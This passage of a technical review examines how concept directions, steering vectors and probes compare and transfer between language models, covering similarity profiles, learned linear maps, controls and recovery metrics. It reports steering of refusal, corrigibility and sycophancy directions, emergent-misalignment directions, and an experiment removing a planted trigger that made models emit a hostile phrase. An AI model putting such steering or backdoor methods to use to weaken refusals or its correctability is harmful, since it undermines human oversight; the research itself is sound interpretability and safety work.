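Directions for the same concept had similar profiles but mostly promoted different words. For each concept, the team applied the model's output layer to the direction and listed the 20 words it favoured most. Only 2.8% of the words on two models' lists for the same concept were on both, compared with 0.1% for lists from different concepts. Concepts with more reproducible profiles did not have more similar word lists. Word fragments and words in other languages explain some of the difference, but restricting the comparison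 to English words raised the overlap only to 5.5%. Two directions can therefore have nearly the same relations to other concepts while their models' output layers translate them into different words, which bears out Fodor and Lepore's worry.

### How much the shared texts explain

All three models processed the same stories, and stories about related concepts resemble one another. To see how this affects the cosines, write aᵢ for the average hidden state on the stories that express concept i and bᵢ for the average on the opposing stories. The direction is aᵢ − bᵢ, so the inner product of two directions is

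vᵢ·vⱼ = aᵢ·aⱼ − aᵢ·bⱼ − bᵢ·aⱼ + bᵢ·bⱼ.

Each term is an average of inner products between individual stories. If the stories about warmth and empathy share words and situations, any representation that puts similar texts close together will give these two concepts a high cosine, even one built from word counts without a language model.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related problem for representational similarity analysis. They think mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain contradictory findings about complex systems and high-dimensional stimuli. Some agreement may also not require training. Yamins and Nayebi note in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) that networks with random weights often predict brain responses well above chance.

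In Laakso and Cottrell's networks, the distances between hidden activations had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the distances between inputs, compared with 0.934 between the hidden distances of different networks. The inputs alone therefore did not determine the geometry of the hidden activations. The shared training task may have done so, since every network learned the same five categories, but it did not guarantee agreement. Networks trained on two very different encodings of the colours had a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute mostly to shorter training.

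The geometry analysis of Scherbakov and colleagues includes no such baseline. They had most of what they needed for one, because they had already computed directions from word frequencies to test how well vocabulary separates the two sides of each pair. If such directions were built over one shared vocabulary, the cosines among them would show how much of the agreement can be predicted from word frequencies. A model with random weights would provide a second baseline. Without these baselines, 0.987 is strong evidence that the three models organise this collection of stories alike, but much weaker evidence that they learned the same relations between concepts.

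Some of what the texts contribute is legitimate, because warmth and empathy go together in ordinary language and a model that represents them well should reflect this. The problem is the part that comes from the habits of the two language models that wrote the stories. Researchers could estimate the effect of these habits by extracting one model's directions from the first writer's stories and the other model's directions from the second writer's.

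### Whether matching the anchors is circular

A profile comparison assumes that politeness in A corresponds to politeness in B before testing whether warmth does. Churchland accepted that the similarity measure needs an initial pairing of points, and that Laakso and Cottrell had paired theirs by the colour that caused them. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected that this looked like cheating, since Churchland wanted an account of meaning that did not depend on causes outside the network. Churchland replied that the colour labels are unnecessary because the points can be paired by their geometry.

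A researcher without labels could try all 24 pairings of the four concepts above and keep the one with the best agreement. But reversing the order warmth, politeness, formality, aloofness leaves A's table unchanged, so on geometry alone, A's warmth matches B's aloofness as well as it matches B's warmth. A long, irregular list of concepts is unlikely to have an exact symmetry like this, though swapping two close neighbours might lower the agreement only slightly.

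Researchers who compare language models have less reason than Churchland to give up labels. They can pair anchors that came from the same contrast dataset and check that each anchor detects its concept in new texts. The argument becomes circular only if warmth and politeness are each the sole evidence for matching the other. A few mismatched anchors among 1,035 would change the rank correlation very little. A confound common to the whole dataset, such as text length, is a bigger problem because it could make the profiles agree across models even if every anchor is correctly paired.

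### Telling neighbouring concepts apart

A high correlation identifies a concept only if the wrong concepts score lower. In Qwen3-8B, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943, while the median cosine between warmth and the other concepts is 0.163. Two directions that close have similar cosines with everything else. If the remaining directions were spread evenly through the space, the profiles of warmth and empathy would also correlate at about 0.94. The concept "exact closed-form solution" scored only 0.868 with its correct counterpart, so no single cut-off could reliably separate right matches from wrong ones.

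The six modes make this problem worse. A mode that accounts for a share s of the directions' squared length contributes to the sum of squared cosines in the table in proportion to s². Given the shares that Scherbakov and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B, the pleasantness mode contributes about 58% of that sum, and the six leading modes together contribute about 90%. Two models could therefore match on these six broad contrasts, differ on most finer distinctions, and still have highly correlated profiles.

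In a retrieval test, the researcher correlates each concept's profile in A with the profile of every concept in B and checks whether the correct one ranks first. Guessing would succeed once in 1,036 attempts. The correlation has to leave out the entries for both concepts being compared, because a direction's cosine with itself is always 1 and would reveal the correct match. A harder version would remove the leading modes from all the directions before computing the profiles.

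Scherbakov and colleagues found that, within each model, every concept's direction was separated from its nearest neighbour by more than 2.4 times the estimated sampling noise. Warmth and empathy are thus different directions in both Qwen and Llama. The researchers do not report a retrieval test between models, so it is still unknown whether Qwen's warmth matches Llama's warmth better than it matches Llama's empathy. Anyone with the released dataset could test this.

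### Global geometry or local neighbourhoods

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between image and text models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that much of the evidence for this is an artefact of model size. When width is large relative to the number of inputs, several popular similarity measures give positive scores to unrelated representations. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score rises by chance.

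The correction is to shuffle the pairing of inputs between the two models many times, repeating the whole analysis each time, including the search over layers. This gives the range of scores that chance can produce. If only 5% of shuffles score above τ, an observed score s (on a scale with maximum 1) becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. It lowered the correlation between linear centered kernel alignment, a widely used measure of global similarity, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a local measure, the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on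 which inputs are close to which, but not on the overall geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the shuffling procedure for measures of both relational structure and distance.

Chance cannot explain the result of Scherbakov and colleagues. Randomly shuffling one of the two lists of 1,035 cosines would give rank correlations with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. They also compared layers at matching depths instead of searching for the best pair. Their result does not contradict that of Gröger and colleagues, who studied individual inputs, different kinds of models and a trend with model size. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over many stories in three language models of similar size.

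But a shuffling test only checks whether two tables are related at all, so passing it would not settle how much the shared stories explain. A table made from word counts would probably pass too. The more useful lesson from Gröger and colleagues is to report a local measure alongside the profile correlation, such as the share of a concept's ten nearest neighbours in A that are also among its ten nearest in B. By chance, this share would be about 1%. The correlation depends mostly on the hundreds of concepts that are not close neighbours, so it could stay high even if the nearest ones differed.

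### When the axes have different scales

Normalisation fixes the cosines within any one transformer, but training can give the same information different scales in two models. Suppose a third model has A's directions with every second coordinate multiplied by 3. The cosines of politeness with warmth, formality and aloofness change from 0.80, 0.60 and 0 to 0.41, 0.91 and 0.79. The rank correlation between these cosines and those in B falls from 1 to −0.5, even though a probe could recover the same information from the third model as from A.

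A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. Yamins and Nayebi offer some hope that the choice of measure matters less for capable networks. They prove that if two networks each solve a hard task with as few units as possible, and a linear map plus a constant shift relates them at two adjacent layers, then their individual units must also correspond. For the common ReLU unit, however, the correspondence holds only up to a separate rescaling of each unit, which alters cosines. The theorems also concern networks that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and a transformer's running sum does not work that way.

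Researchers can instead compare directions by how they affect the output, or whiten the hidden states before computing cosines. Whitening rescales the space so that hidden states from ordinary texts vary equally along every axis, which would give A and its stretched version identical profiles. But it also magnifies the axes along which hidden states barely vary, where an estimated direction may be mostly noise.

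## Carrying a direction through a learned linear map

Similarity profiles can disagree when two models hold the same information at different scales. A researcher can instead fit a linear map from the source model's hidden states to the target model's, using texts that both have processed. The map turns a direction from the source model into a vector of the target model's width. The researcher can then test this carried direction against the native one inside the target model.

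### The procedure

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in five steps that are typical of the method.

1. Choose a layer in each model. They took layers 14, 14 and 21, each about 44% of the way through.
2. Run the same neutral texts through both models. They used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut in half, without any concept labels. The models split text into different tokens, so they recorded only the hidden state at the last token of each text.
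3. Fit an affine map, which multiplies the source state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, the offset, to predict the target state.
4. Carry the direction into the target model and rescale it to length 1. Hidden states at these layers have a typical length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so the original length would mean little.
5. Use the carried direction in the target model for detection or steering, and compute its recovery, the share of the native direction's effect that it reproduces.

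The test is informative because the researchers fit the map before they introduce the concept. For any two directions, some matrix maps one to the other, so a map fitted to match that pair would be no evidence that they represent the same concept.

### What each kind of map can express

Let h_A and h_B be the hidden states of the source model A and the target model B on the same text, with d_A and d_B entries. Ridge regression chooses the matrix M and the offset b that minimise

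Σ |h_B − M h_A − b|² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the texts, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and α is a positive penalty chosen on held-out texts. Write x and y for the states of A and B after subtracting their averages m_A and m_B. The solution is

M = (Σ y xᵀ)(Σ x xᵀ + αI)⁻¹ and b = m_B − M m_A,

where I is the identity matrix.

The penalty keeps the solution stable. Between two models of width 4,096, M has almost 17 million entries, and without a penalty many of them would fit chance features of the texts. But the penalty also shrinks what M carries along axes where the source model's states vary little. If the squared variation along a principal axis of A's states totals s, ridge multiplies what plain least squares would carry along that axis by s/(s + α). Rescaling the result to length 1 cannot fully correct this when a direction combines axes of high and low variation,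 because the low-variation components have shrunk more.

The orthogonal, or Procrustes, map allows only rotations and reflections. It starts from the singular value decomposition Σ y xᵀ = U S Vᵀ, which pairs axes of A with axes of B and gives the strength of each pairing in S. The map Q = U Vᵀ keeps the pairings and drops the strengths. If B is A with its second coordinate multiplied by 3, ridge with a small penalty recovers the stretch and maps (1, 1) to (1, 3). If A's coordinates also vary independently, Q leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and its cosine with the correct answer, (1, 3), is 0.89. An orthogonal map may still work better on real models because it has less freedom to fit chance patterns in the data.

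Unequal widths limit linear maps in both directions. Gemma-2-9B has a width of 3,584 and Gemma-2-2B a width of 2,304, so a linear map from the larger to the smaller sends at least 1,280 independent directions to zero. Two concepts that differ only along those directions become identical. A map from the smaller to the larger need not lose anything, but every direction it carries lies in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. A randomly oriented direction native to the larger model would have about 64% of its squared length in that subspace, so even the best carried direction would have a cosine of only about 0.8 with it. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as a partial reason why large sets of features carried into a wider model describe its states poorly.

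Losing dimensions can affect a model's predictions less than one would expect from the number lost. Chen and colleagues mapped the states of GPT-2 medium into the narrower space of GPT-2 small and back, then ran the rest of GPT-2 medium on the result. Its error in predicting the next token rose by only 1.4%. The same round trip from Gemma-2-9B through Gemma-2-2B raised the error by 13%.

### Separate rules for steering directions and probes

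A steering direction δ is a displacement, so the map carries it forward to Mδ, as a change of basis would. The offset cancels because the map adds it to both the steered and the unsteered state.

A probe has to go through the transpose of the reverse map. Suppose a second regression predicts A's states from B's, so that h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The probe's score in A is then

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

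The carried probe is Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts all scores equally and leaves their order alone.

Take a source model of width two and a target model whose state is always h_B = (h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂). Steering A by (1, 0) raises h₁ by 1, which raises the first and third entries in B, so the carried displacement is (1, 0, 1). The probe (1, 0) reads h₁. Ridge regression from B to A, with a penalty close to zero, gives

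N = [2/3, −1/3, 1/3; −1/3, 2/3, 1/3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The carried probe is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), and its score is 2h₁/3 − h₂/3 + (h₁ + h₂)/3 = h₁, as it should be. Pushing the probe forward through M would give (1, 0, 1), which reads 2h₁ + h₂. If h₁ stood for sentiment and h₂ for length, a long negative review could then outscore a short positive one.

The probe (1, 0, 0) also recovers h₁ in B, although its cosine with the carried probe is only 0.82. Both probes work because B's states all lie in the plane where the third entry is the sum of the other two, and the difference between the probes is perpendicular to that plane. Scores on texts are therefore a better way than cosine to compare a carried probe with a native one.

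Inverting M is a poor substitute for fitting the reverse map. Suppose a number in A and a number in B each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.7. The best prediction of either number multiplies the other by 0.7, whereas inverting the forward prediction multiplies by 1.43 and magnifies the noise. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (ICML 2025) used the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse, to map states from Llama-3.2-3B back to Llama-3.2-1B, but it failed on most prompts. Chen and colleagues trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty for round trips that do not return to the starting point. An orthogonal map avoids the problem because its reverse map is Qᵀ and both rules give Qw.

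### The hypothesis of common features

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose a reason why such maps should exist. They suppose that models with the same tokenizer and training data express a common set of features in different coordinates. Each text activates the features with strengths that do not depend on the model. The weighted sum of the feature vectors is a point z in a shared space with more dimensions than either model, and each model holds a linear image of it:

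h_A = P_A z + b_A and h_B = P_B z + b_B.

If z could be recovered from h_A, applying P_B would give h_B, and the whole route from A to B would be affine.

In general, z cannot be recovered, because P_A reduces the number of dimensions. Suppose z has three entries, A keeps the first two, and B keeps the first and third. A map from A can supply the third entry only to the extent that the first two predict it in ordinary text. Bello and colleagues state their hypothesis as an approximate equality, which allows for some loss, but they do not say how much. Without a limit on the loss, the hypothesis would be hard to refute.

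They also looked for common features with sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into a large number of feature vectors. They fitted a linear map from 16,384 feature vectors of Gemma-2-9B to 16,384 of Gemma-2-2B and found a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. However, if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the 2B set has a total length of √16,384 = 128. A regression with 3,584 inputs removes about 22% of the squared length by chance, leaving an error of 113 even for unrelated vectors. Random matrices would leave larger errors simply if their entries were larger. There is also no reason for feature 100 in one autoencoder to correspond to feature 100 in the other. This comparison therefore gives the hypothesis little support, and the case for it depends on the experiments that carry directions between models.

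### Maps fitted on general text

Bello and colleagues fitted one affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on 10 million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of general text. They used it to carry steering directions for 13 traits, such as openness and narcissism, into the larger model. On each test question, they measured how strongly the larger model preferred the answer that shows the trait. Across questions, its preferences when steered with the carried directions and with the native ones had average correlations between 0.73 and 0.98.

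These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the questions themselves differ. Without any steering, the two lists of preferences are identical and their correlation is 1, so weak steering in a random direction would also give a high correlation. Bello and colleagues' formula for carrying a direction also adds the offset. With an offset of (0, 4, 0) in the example above, the formula would turn the opposite displacements (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (1, 4, 1) and (−1, 4, −1), whose cosine is 0.78 instead of −1.

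Chen and colleagues ran a more revealing test, with an outcome that is easy to check. They fitted maps between the same two Gemma models on English web text, then used them to carry directions that make a model respond in another language. The table gives the percentage of responses in the intended language for five of the 20 languages, and the average over all 20. Without steering, no language exceeded 1%.

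| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

The German direction carries almost perfectly both ways between the models. The Greek direction barely carries from the small model to the large one, although each model's own Greek direction works very well. Languages that are more common in the web text tended to carry better, which suggests that some of the failures come from the map rather than the models. A carried direction can also work better than the native one. The carried French direction makes Gemma-2-9B answer in French, so the model must have such a direction, but extracting one from French and English texts in the model itself did not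 find it.

Probes also transferred through learned linear maps. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and applied them to states mapped from the 160-million-parameter version. Their average accuracy over eight classification datasets was similar to that of probes trained on the larger model. Working across model families, Sadeghi and Becker found that probes usually kept more of their performance than steering directions did.

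Together, these experiments support a limited version of the hypothesis. One map, fitted without reference to any concept, carries many directions well enough to work but carries others badly. The successes would be unlikely if the models' coordinates were unrelated. In the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues found that features of sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features of meaning tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Even when a transfer succeeds, the map may have carried something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself.

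### Maps fitted on the concept's own texts

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested eleven concepts in Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They fitted each map by plain least squares without an offset, using the concept's own contrast texts in their main experiment. The carried directions worked almost exactly as well as native ones. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it, Llama2's own direction raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 63.8% to 91.2%, and directions carried from the other two models raised it to 91.4%.

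This agreement could come from arithmetic alone. If there are fewer contrast texts than the source model has dimensions (at least 3,584 here), least squares can usually reproduce every target state exactly. The map then also reproduces the averages, so it sends the source's mean difference to the target's mean difference, which is the native direction, even if the two models have nothing in common.

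Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on the texts of a different concept, which avoids this circularity. For happiness, a language model rated the steered responses from 0 to 10. Recovery across the six source-target pairs ranged from 68% to 122% with maps fitted on the happiness texts, but from 2% to 112% with maps fitted on another concept's texts, where it was about a quarter or less in three pairs. Some of this loss may arise because the carried vectors are too short, since a map can shrink a direction that its texts did not cover.

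The overall counts make the drop look smaller. Huang and colleagues count any improvement over the unsteered model as a success, and report that steering failed in 4 of 216 cases with maps from the same concept and in 17 of 216 with maps from another. Their detailed results show more failures by that standard. Of the 108 scores listed for each type of map, 10 are worse than the unsteered score with maps from the same concept and 22 with maps from another.

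Their experiment without a map is more convincing. Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B have the same width, so a direction from one can be added to the other unchanged. Adding Llama2's corrigibility direction this way lowered Llama3.1's probability of the corrigible answer from 81.6% to 48.1%, close to chance. Adding the mapped direction instead raised it to 90.6%.

Oozeer and colleagues also fitted their maps on data containing the behaviour they wanted to transfer. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to reply with a fixed hostile phrase whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. To remove the behaviour, they replaced the target model's states at the tag with mapped states from a source model given a harmless tag. They report that this worked on 96% of the prompts where using the target's own states from the harmless tag worked. The calculation should include the offset here because the map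 is applied to whole states, not displacements.

They also compared affine maps with a small nonlinear network. The two performed about equally well between the Llama models, but in the Qwen pair the affine map was far less accurate and did not reliably converge in training. The least-squares affine map can be computed exactly, so the lack of convergence reflects the training method more than the Qwen models. The exact solution might still have been worse than the nonlinear map, which would count against a purely linear relation between those two models.

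### Maps fitted on the output vocabulary

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their maps without running any text through the models. Language models with the same tokenizer have an output vector for each of the same tokens, so the vectors can be paired by token. They used least squares to map 100,000 of one model's output vectors to another's, then applied the same map to steering directions from the middle layers. Directions from the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly affected the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way as its own directions did. A direction for preferring immediate rewards, carried from the 8B model to the 3B model, was closest to the output vectors of words such as "simpler" and "immediate".

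The score of a token is the inner product u·h of its output vector u with the final hidden state h. Suppose the map F sends the source's output vectors to the target's. Adding a displacement δ_B to the target's hidden state changes the token scores as adding δ_A does in the source if (Fu)·δ_B = u·δ_A for every u, which means Fᵀδ_B = δ_A. Lee and colleagues instead used δ_B = Fδ_A, and it is somewhat surprising that this works. This choice meets the condition when F preserves lengths and angles, and meets it up to a change of length if F also scales everything uniformly.

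F may come close to this for the models that Lee and colleagues steered. They compared the cosines between the output vectors of 20,000 tokens and found that these were highly correlated across most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. The correlations were low for the Gemma 2 models, which the steering experiments did not include, so the method would be riskier to use on them.

### Choosing the layers

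The usual rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. Layer ℓ of a target with L_B layers pairs with layer ℓL_A/L_B, rounded down, of a source with L_A layers. For example, layer 21 of a 42-layer target pairs with layer 16 of a 32-layer source.

Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose states had the strongest linear correlation with it. For the Gemma models, this paired layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, at almost the same relative depth. For the Pythia models, it paired layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12, so correlation and relative depth do not always select the same layer. Bello and colleagues recommend similar relative depths, yet their 13-trait experiment used layer 20 in both Gemma models, 77% of the way through one and 48% through the other. Their directions still transferred, so a successful transfer does not show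 that the two layers are at the same stage of the computation.

A target layer may have no single counterpart in the source model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a network that gives every source layer a weight for each target layer. The weights for a target layer add up to 1 and depend on the prompt. The network uses these weights to average the source states, then applies a nonlinear map that is the same for all layers. Sudakov and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

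The learned weights scored 0.83 on one measure of how well mapped states retrieve their counterparts between models of similar size, compared with 0.73 for matching layers by relative depth. From smaller to larger models, the scores were 0.81 and 0.69. Both versions used the same kind of nonlinear map, so the choice of layers explains the difference. Deeper target layers generally used deeper source layers, but each used a range of neighbouring source layers, and restricting each target layer to one or a few lowered every retrieval score.

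This map is accurate, but it makes directions harder to compare. It is nonlinear and its weights change with the prompt, so there is no fixed matrix M, and the same displacement in the source becomes a different vector for each text. Sudakov and colleagues avoid the problem by mapping whole states and applying the target's probe to them. With a probe that detects hallucinations, this worked better than the other alignment methods they tried.

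Bello and colleagues sketch a linear alternative but did not train it because of the resources it would require. It would predict a target state from all the source layers at once, as h_B = Σᵢ Aᵢhᵢ + b, where hᵢ is the state at source layer i. The steering rule would still apply: if δᵢ is the concept's mean difference at layer i, the carried direction is Σᵢ Aᵢδᵢ. Until someone tests such a map, low recovery between two single layers is weak evidence that the target lacks a feature, since the missing part may be in a neighbouring source layer. A researcher can try several pairs of layers, as long as they report the best pair's recovery on texts that they did not use to choose it.

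## What a successful transfer between models shows

When a carried direction works in the target model, researchers often conclude that the two models encode the concept in corresponding ways. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The carried direction has the intended effect in the target.
2. Other directions of the same size do not have this effect.
3. The researchers fitted the map without using the concept.
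4. So both models encode the concept along directions that correspond under the map.

The comparison in step 2 is needed because pushing the model hard in any direction might produce the same effect. The restriction in step 3 guards against a match that the map itself might create.

Recovery measures how well the carried direction works. If E₀ is the behaviour without steering, and E_native and E_carried are the behaviour with each direction, recovery is

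R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀).

Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests when unsteered, 82% when steered with its own refusal direction, and 42% with one transferred from another model. Recovery is the transferred direction's effect divided by the native direction's effect, here 40/80, or 50%. It can exceed 100% if the native direction is a poor estimate, and it means little if the native direction hardly works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) discusses a study by Agarwal that uses a win rate, which counts only how often an effect occurs, whereas recovery reflects its size.

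### Carried directions that did no better than random ones

Fine-tuning a chat model on insecure code can change how it answers unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. On 115 test prompts, each original model gave 4 responses with unrequested code, and the fine-tuned versions gave 43 to 76.

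Syed computed a direction for each fine-tuned model by subtracting the original model's average hidden state on these prompts from the fine-tuned model's. Steering each fine-tuned model against its own direction removed 21 to 51 of the responses with code. In three of the models, random and orthogonal directions of the same length removed at most 2. In Gemma, the random control failed with one random seed and passed with three others.

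Syed then used ridge regression to carry the directions between models. Six of the twelve carried directions removed 13 to 46 responses, but for all six, a random direction of equal length removed at least half as many. For five of them, so did a direction orthogonal to the tested one. Syed describes the effects as comparable and concludes that the carried directions are not specific. The detailed results list only whether each control passed, so a failing control may have had half the carried direction's effect or all of it.

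In Llama, a random control direction as long as the native one removed at most 2 responses, while one as long as the direction carried from Qwen removed at least 23. Syed's formula does not rescale directions after carrying them, so the carried directions were probably much longer than the native ones. At that length, almost any direction may have disrupted the unwanted behaviour.

The choice of layer may have made this worse. Syed used the final layer, where the original and fine-tuned states were easiest to separate, and added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. The model uses the final layer's state at that position only to predict the next token, so the vector could directly change only the first token of the response. If a response would have opened with code, replacing its first token with almost anything else might turn it into ordinary prose.

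The map may also have transferred little of the concept. Syed fitted it on "aligned activations", and the paper uses "aligned" to describe the models before fine-tuning. If "aligned" means the same thing in both places, the fitting data included no examples of the change that fine-tuning causes. In addition, the states from 115 prompts span at most 115 of the 1,536 or more dimensions in these models, and ridge regression maps any component outside that span to zero.

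Counting responses with code is a weak test of a suppressing effect, because disrupting a behaviour is easier than producing it. When Syed added the native directions to the original models, the number of responses with code rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and stayed at 4 in the other three. The experiment shows that a large change in behaviour is poor evidence of transfer without controls, but the four models may still have corresponding directions.

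### Recovery across 110 pairs of models

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) obtained much more specific transfer. They transferred directions between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their refusal direction was the mean difference between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added the transferred direction to the target model's hidden states and counted how often the model refused 64 new, harmless instructions.

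The researchers also transferred two probes between models. The first scores candidate answers to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions. To make it, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right answer, then averaged this difference over 50 labelled questions. The second probe detects sentiment in film reviews.

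The researchers fitted a general map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. For another map, they added unlabelled texts of the kind each direction applies to: 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, the answer candidates for 200 questions per dataset, or 256 reviews. The table gives percentage recovery for refusal and the two question sets. For sentiment, it gives the difference in accuracy from the target's own probe, in percentage points.

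| Map or control | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | −7.8 |
| General questions and texts of the relevant kind | 102 | 88 | 98 | +0.2 |
| General questions and similar texts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | −0.9 |
| School mathematics questions only | 2 | −66 | 15 | −32.0 |
| Random source direction, carried by the general map | 0 | −149 | −3 | −42.0 |
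| Random target direction | 1 | −150 | −6 | −37.3 |

Recovery on ARC is measured relative to the accuracy a model reaches by choosing the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. A random direction is less accurate than this baseline, which produces the large negative values.

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name three jobs related to programming, which it normally does. A refusal direction transferred from Qwen2.5-7B with the general map did not change the start of its response. When the map's data included harmful and harmless instructions, the transferred direction produced the same refusal as Llama's own direction.

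Armstrong and colleagues avoided several of the problems in Syed's experiment. They steered at middle layers for nearly all targets, and they tested every direction, including the controls, at a strength that worked for the native direction. They also measured a behaviour that the model had to produce, refusal of harmless requests, which generic disruption rarely causes. Their maps explained 47% of the variance in held-out states at the middle layer and 34% at the final layer. Nobody has tested Syed's misalignment directions under similar conditions, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

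The averages for the general map combine very different results across models. Mean refusal recovery was 12% when Qwen2.5-7B was the target and 81% when Gemma-2-2B was. The 102% figure applies to one steering strength per target. Over the whole range of strengths, measured in a single run, recovery was 95% with the added instructions and 67% without them.

### What each control rules out

Each control tests the alternative explanation listed in the last column. If the control direction does not produce the effect, that result counts against the explanation.

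| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw a random direction in the target | Any push of this size works |
| Orthogonal | Remove a random direction's component along the native one | A push that leaves the native direction unchanged works |
| Mapped random | Carry a random source direction through the map | The map turns any direction into one that works |
| Main axes | Combine the axes along which hidden states vary most, with random weights | Any push along these axes works |
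| Sign-shuffled | In each contrast pair, choose at random which text counts as positive, then extract again | Any direction extracted from these texts works |

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered a Qwen model from English to Chinese and used random directions of equal length as a control. The steering direction made 99.4% of the output Chinese, compared with 2.7% for the random directions. In a wide model, a random direction is already almost perpendicular to the native one, so making it exactly perpendicular usually changes little.

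The mapped random control used by Armstrong and colleagues is weaker than it may appear. They mapped the random directions with the general map, although the best results came from maps with added texts. Most of a random source direction's length also lies along axes where the source's states barely vary, and ridge regression shrinks those components heavily. A fairer control would use random directions that the map preserves as well as it preserves the concept direction.

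It also matters how the sizes of directions are matched, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore scaled each direction until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral text by the same amount. In Qwen3-14B, they tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Random directions scaled this way still produced 26.5% of that direction's effect on average.

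Luo and colleagues also made 320 sign-shuffled directions, and four of them had a larger effect than the original direction. All four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Shuffling often fails to remove the concept. For example, if every contrast pair has the difference (1, 0), any nonzero shuffled average also lies along (1, 0), and rescaling turns it into the original direction or its opposite. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. A researcher should report these cosines, because a shuffled direction may work only because it is close to the original.

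The same experiment shows that a direction can have most of the original's effect without closely matching it. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the original had 73% of its effect on average, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. If other models behave similarly, a carried direction could recover 85% of the native effect while pointing about 60 degrees away from the native one. Luo and colleagues measured this for one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact figures may not generalise.

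Comparison with random directions also cannot show whether an effect is specific to the intended concept or belongs to a broader one. Murphy and Brostow transferred directions for object names from language models into image classifiers trained without text. About two-thirds of the increase in the target class's score also appeared in the scores of closely related classes. The target class's score rose more than that of every closely related class in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Similarly, a transferred direction for warmth should have to outperform a transferred direction for a related concept, such as empathy.

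None of the controls in the table tests whether the source model contributes more than the texts do. A word-count baseline, like the one suggested for similarity profiles, would test this. A researcher could fit a map from word counts to the target's states, then use it to carry over the difference in word counts between harmful and harmless instructions. If this recovered as much refusal as a direction from a language model, the transfer would provide little evidence about the source model. This is a realistic concern because Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that untrained models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864 by centered kernel alignment) than trained ones were (0.612).

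### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences between their maps by how well the fitting texts cover a direction. Let aᵢ be the direction's component along the i-th principal axis of the source states used to fit the map, and let sᵢ be the total squared variation along that axis. The coverage score is the length of what remains after ridge regression with penalty α has multiplied each component by sᵢ/(sᵢ + α), divided by the original length:

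c = √(Σ aᵢ²(sᵢ/(sᵢ + α))² / Σ aᵢ²).

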